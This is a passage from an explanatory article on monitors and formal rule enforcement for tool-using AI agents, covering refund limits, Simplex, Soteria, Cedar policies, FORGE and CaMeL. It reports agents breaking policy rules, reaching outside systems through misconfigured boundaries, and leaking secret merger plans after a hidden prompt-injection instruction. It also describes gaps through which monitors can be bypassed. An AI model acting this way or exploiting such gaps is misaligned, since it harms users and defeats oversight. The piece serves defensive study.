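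Adding a ten-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a customer still unpaid on the eleventh day is a definite violation. The monitor still can't enforce the rule, because it can stop the agent but can't keep the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

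Monitors that can also hold back, drop or insert actions can enforce somewhat more. Suppose the shop requires the agent either to pay a refund and record the returned item, or to do neither. A run with only the payment breaks this rule, but recording the item later fixes the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor can enforce it by holding the payment until the agent also asks to record the item, then releasing both. This works only if the agent doesn't need to see the payment go through before it asks to record the item. For a duty such as emailing a receipt, the monitor can send the email itself.

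Monitors can't enforce population constraints either, for a different reason. Suppose the shop wants to refuse the same share of valid claims from men as from women, much as Amsterdam wanted equal shares of wrong flags. No single conversation can break this rule. Treating the shop's whole history as one long run doesn't help, because the first wrongly refused claim makes the shares unequal and later decisions can make them equal again. The monitor therefore has no point at which it should step in.

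Even for a safety property, the monitor needs enough memory to enforce the rule, every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the program must be unable to tamper with it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. For example, the shop's agent might have another tool that issues store credit. Agents under test in 2026 reached real outside systems because people had misconfigured the boundaries meant to contain them.

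### Simplex and shielding

Blocking a refund usually changes nothing, but blocking a command to a moving machine may be unsafe if no other command replaces it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this problem in the 1990s. A complicated controller normally runs the machine, while a much simpler one, which engineers can verify, stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

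A driverless car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a simple controller that can only brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand control to the simple controller as soon as an obstacle is within 42 metres. If it waited until the next step would cause a collision, it would act far too late.

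Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Before learning starts, a program uses a model of the environment to work out which actions in each state leave a way to stay safe afterwards. The shield then offers the learner only those actions, or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Its guarantee covers only the events included in the model.

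Agents that use tools can get stuck in the same way. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a customer's ticket to rebook it. The monitor correctly allows the cancellation, then correctly blocks the new booking because it breaks a rule, and the customer is left without a flight.

### Checking the plan before the first action

He and colleagues designed Soteria to look further ahead. It combines a monitor with a proof about the agent's plan:

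1. An LLM drafts formal rules from the written policy, and people correct and complete them. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 rules for the airline.
2. For each request, an LLM writes a plan as a short program with branches.
3. A program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, gives each tool acceptable inputs and never gets stuck. If the proof fails, the LLM revises the plan, up to eight times.
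4. The agent follows the plan, and a monitor checks each call in case the agent departs from it or the proof was incomplete.

One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling any reservation, to check that the customer hasn't flown any of its flights. In the paper's example, a draft plan would look up the reservation and cancel it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. The plan leaves out the check on flown flights, so the verifier rejects it before the agent takes any action.

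With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks, mainly because of the monitor. In a test without it, agents with verified plans still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. The result with Soteria has limited meaning, however, because the system enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. While auditing the results, they corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones, which suggests that it is easy to introduce errors and omissions when translating a policy into rules.

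The plans mostly helped agents finish their work. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% with only its prompt. But it finished 18.6% of the long computer jobs with Soteria, compared with 30.2% with only its prompt (11.6% without a violation). Three of the models got no more of those jobs done with Soteria than without it, and two of those three got fewer done, although He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful. The average cost of an airline task with Opus rose from 32 to 80 cents because Soteria makes a new plan after each message from the customer.

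Soteria can also check some rules that require the agent to act later, such as one that requires it to read a file back after writing it. The verifier proves that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and the software checks for unmet requirements when the agent declares the task complete. This replaces "eventually reads the file" with "does not finish before reading the file", which is a safety property in Schneider's terms. It does not guarantee that the agent reads the file, because the agent could crash first.

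The test compared Soteria with other systems, including AgentSpec (2025), a language for writing monitor rules. Each AgentSpec rule specifies a trigger (such as a refund call), a condition to test, and a response (such as stopping the call or asking a person). AgentSpec reduced Opus's violations on the airline tasks from 11 to 7. A deterministic monitor lets a violation through when no rule covers it, so the AgentSpec rules probably covered less than the 24 formulas used for scoring. He et al. ran this comparison themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better rules.

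A monitor that checks only calls that change something misses some duties. Kang and colleagues point to telecoms support, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, often without changing any record. Their system follows a chart of the required steps and reminds the agent of the next one. It raised the share of telecoms tasks that GPT 5.4 got right four times in a row from 19% to 61%. But an LLM judges whether each step is complete, and if the agent ignores a reminder and immediately repeats a blocked call, the system lets the call through.

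### Two refunds of 150 dollars

A perfectly enforced limit of 200 dollars per refund allows two refunds of 150. The shop wanted to limit what one customer could get from the agent, but the specification covers only a single call. Each repair makes the monitor depend on more information:

| Limit | What the monitor has to know | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 dollars per refund | The amount in this call | Two refunds of 150 in one conversation |
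| 200 dollars per conversation | The total so far in this conversation | A second conversation |
| 200 dollars per customer per month | The month's total, and who the customer is | A second account, or 200 on 31 January and 200 on 1 February |
| 200 dollars per customer in any 30 days | The date of every refund, and who the customer is | A second account, or a refund for an item that wasn't faulty |

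The monthly total also has to be accurate when two agents serve the same customer at once. Each monitor may read a total of zero and approve 150 dollars before either has recorded its refund. The shop can prevent this by making the check and the update a single step in its database, so the second request has to wait for the first.

A limit on each customer's total refunds fails if one person can pass as several, and identity is hard to verify. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against fraudsters, treats identity verification as the most important single control. In its simulated bank, a caller has to match two of four personal details, so someone who has stolen two of them is verified, and the monitor then counts refunds against the wrong person. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that its own rule-based checks are deterministic, but that this does not make them correct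 or complete.

### Cedar policies in Amazon's agent service

Amazon sells a monitor of this type as part of its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, explain that it sits at a gateway between the agent and its tools and applies rules in Cedar, a language that Amazon built for deciding who may do what. Leaving out the full names of the tool and the gateway, the shop's limit would look like this:

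`permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource) when { context.input.amount <= 200 };`

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool call, and the context contains the call's values. The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, so a refund of 350 dollars fails even if no rule forbids it. A "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. If the shop forbids refunds on gift cards, a colleague can't accidentally allow them by adding a broad "permit" rule elsewhere.

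Before the rules take effect, an automated reasoning program checks for rules that would allow everything, block everything or have no effect. It considers all possible requests, which testing can't do. But it can't detect that the shop meant to limit refunds to 200 dollars a month, since a limit per refund is also a sensible rule. Cedar also doesn't store information between requests, so the shop would have to track the monthly total elsewhere, most simply in the refund tool.

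Buliani and colleagues, who work at Amazon, write that the rules hold however anyone prompts the agent and whatever bugs the customer's code contains. This is true only of calls that pass through the gateway with the correct details, so the rules can fail if a bug gives the agent another route to the payment system or the customer's code attaches the wrong identity to a request. They report no measurements of how much useful work the rules block.

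The shop can also describe its rules in ordinary language and have the service generate the Cedar code, which brings back the risk of mistranslation. Yu and colleagues measured this risk with their own compiler, NOMOS. The LLM turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform authentication, which would have made authentication impossible. Using simple checks against the list of tools, without a solver or another LLM, the compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's draft rules and 13% of the shop's.

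With the remaining rules in force, the share of changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop. Some violations remained because the researchers scored the calls against a fuller set of handwritten rules than the one enforced. The agent also made 116 changes at the airline instead of 353, but completed more tasks correctly.

### Rules about where data came from

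Limits on amounts don't help when an agent follows instructions from the wrong person. An attacker can hide an instruction such as "send the internal data to this address" in a document, and an agent that reads the document may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that tracks what may have influenced each action. It records every message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier ones each depends on. A typical rule blocks an email if it meets three conditions:

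- it goes to someone outside the organisation
- it depends, directly or through other steps, on untrusted text
- it depends in the same way on secret data

In a small test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini not to leak anything and then gave it a document containing a hidden instruction disguised as a compliance audit. The model sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, no plans reached the attacker in five trials under each of three sets of rules, and the agent still sent every legitimate email.

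FORGE's design guarantees that no action the rules deny takes place, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Recording the facts accurately can be difficult. For example, one airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer didn't ask for any, so the software has to work out from the conversation whether the customer did.

A monitor cannot tell from a single run whether a secret influenced an email, because that depends on what the agent would have written without the secret. Schneider pointed out that monitors therefore have to enforce a stricter rule. FORGE treats an LLM's message as dependent on everything it has read so far, so once an agent has read both a secret file and an outside document, the rule blocks all its external emails, including harmless ones.

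CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's choice of actions. One LLM sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as a date or an address, but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the values against the rules before each tool call. An attacker can still plant a false address in a document, but can't add a step to the program.

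Tests on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, give some idea of the drawbacks of such protection. The figures for CaMeL are from a summary of its results by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, which uses an LLM to write new rules for each request.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
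| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| CaMeL | zero with it for some models | 84% → 77% |
| Progent (banking only) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS (banking only) | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The rows use different models and tasks, so only the last two can be compared directly, and with 16 banking tasks the 8-point difference between them could easily be chance. CaMeL's loss ranged from 3 to 32 points depending on the model. Monitors can also increase usefulness. In customer service, where the error messages can steer an agent back to the correct procedure, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% at the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% at the shop. But Kang and colleagues report that with code guards from an earlier system, ToolGuard, GPT 5.4 completed 21% of permitted airline changes, down from 43% without them.

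Because of a specification gap, Yu and colleagues' banking rule blocks some payments the user wants and allows some the user doesn't want. The rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the rule blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the file. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent redirected a planted payment to someone the user had paid before, and the rule allowed it. The benchmark didn't count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user's money still went to the wrong person.

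### Are hard guarantees impossible?

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that it is "practically impossible" to get hard guarantees from AI technology itself, and that laws and companies should limit how people use it. The New York University researchers draw on DBOT, a group of LLM agents they built to value companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. The professor gives the same valuation if asked twice in a day, but DBOT's valuations vary. About two-thirds of its valuations of a company fall within 7% of their average, and the researchers could not eliminate the variation.

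DBOT's builders attribute the variation in its valuations to the transformer architecture behind LLMs. That claim is too strong, since engineers have made LLMs on their own servers exactly repeatable. DBOT's builders may not have that option if they rent a model from another company. Even a repeatable DBOT could give the same bad valuation every time, and no monitor could block it, because nobody can write an exact test for a correct valuation.

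Dhar and Sedoc's conclusion is about right for the model alone, since nobody can prove that a large LLM will never propose a refund of 350 dollars. The shop doesn't need that proof, because the monitor blocks the refund whatever the model proposes. If "the technology" includes the software around the model, the shop can have hard guarantees for any safety property that it can state exactly and whose facts it can observe, provided that every call goes through the monitor. Dhar and Sedoc seem to allow for this when they recommend "harnesses" with controls such as age verification, though they count these as limits on use.

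Their advice to measure and disclose variation applies best to decisions the monitor leaves to the agent. For every claim below 200 dollars, the agent still judges whether the item was faulty. It can pay a dishonest customer 45 dollars or turn away an honest one without breaking a rule. The shop can find out how often that happens only by having people review a sample of the agent's decisions.
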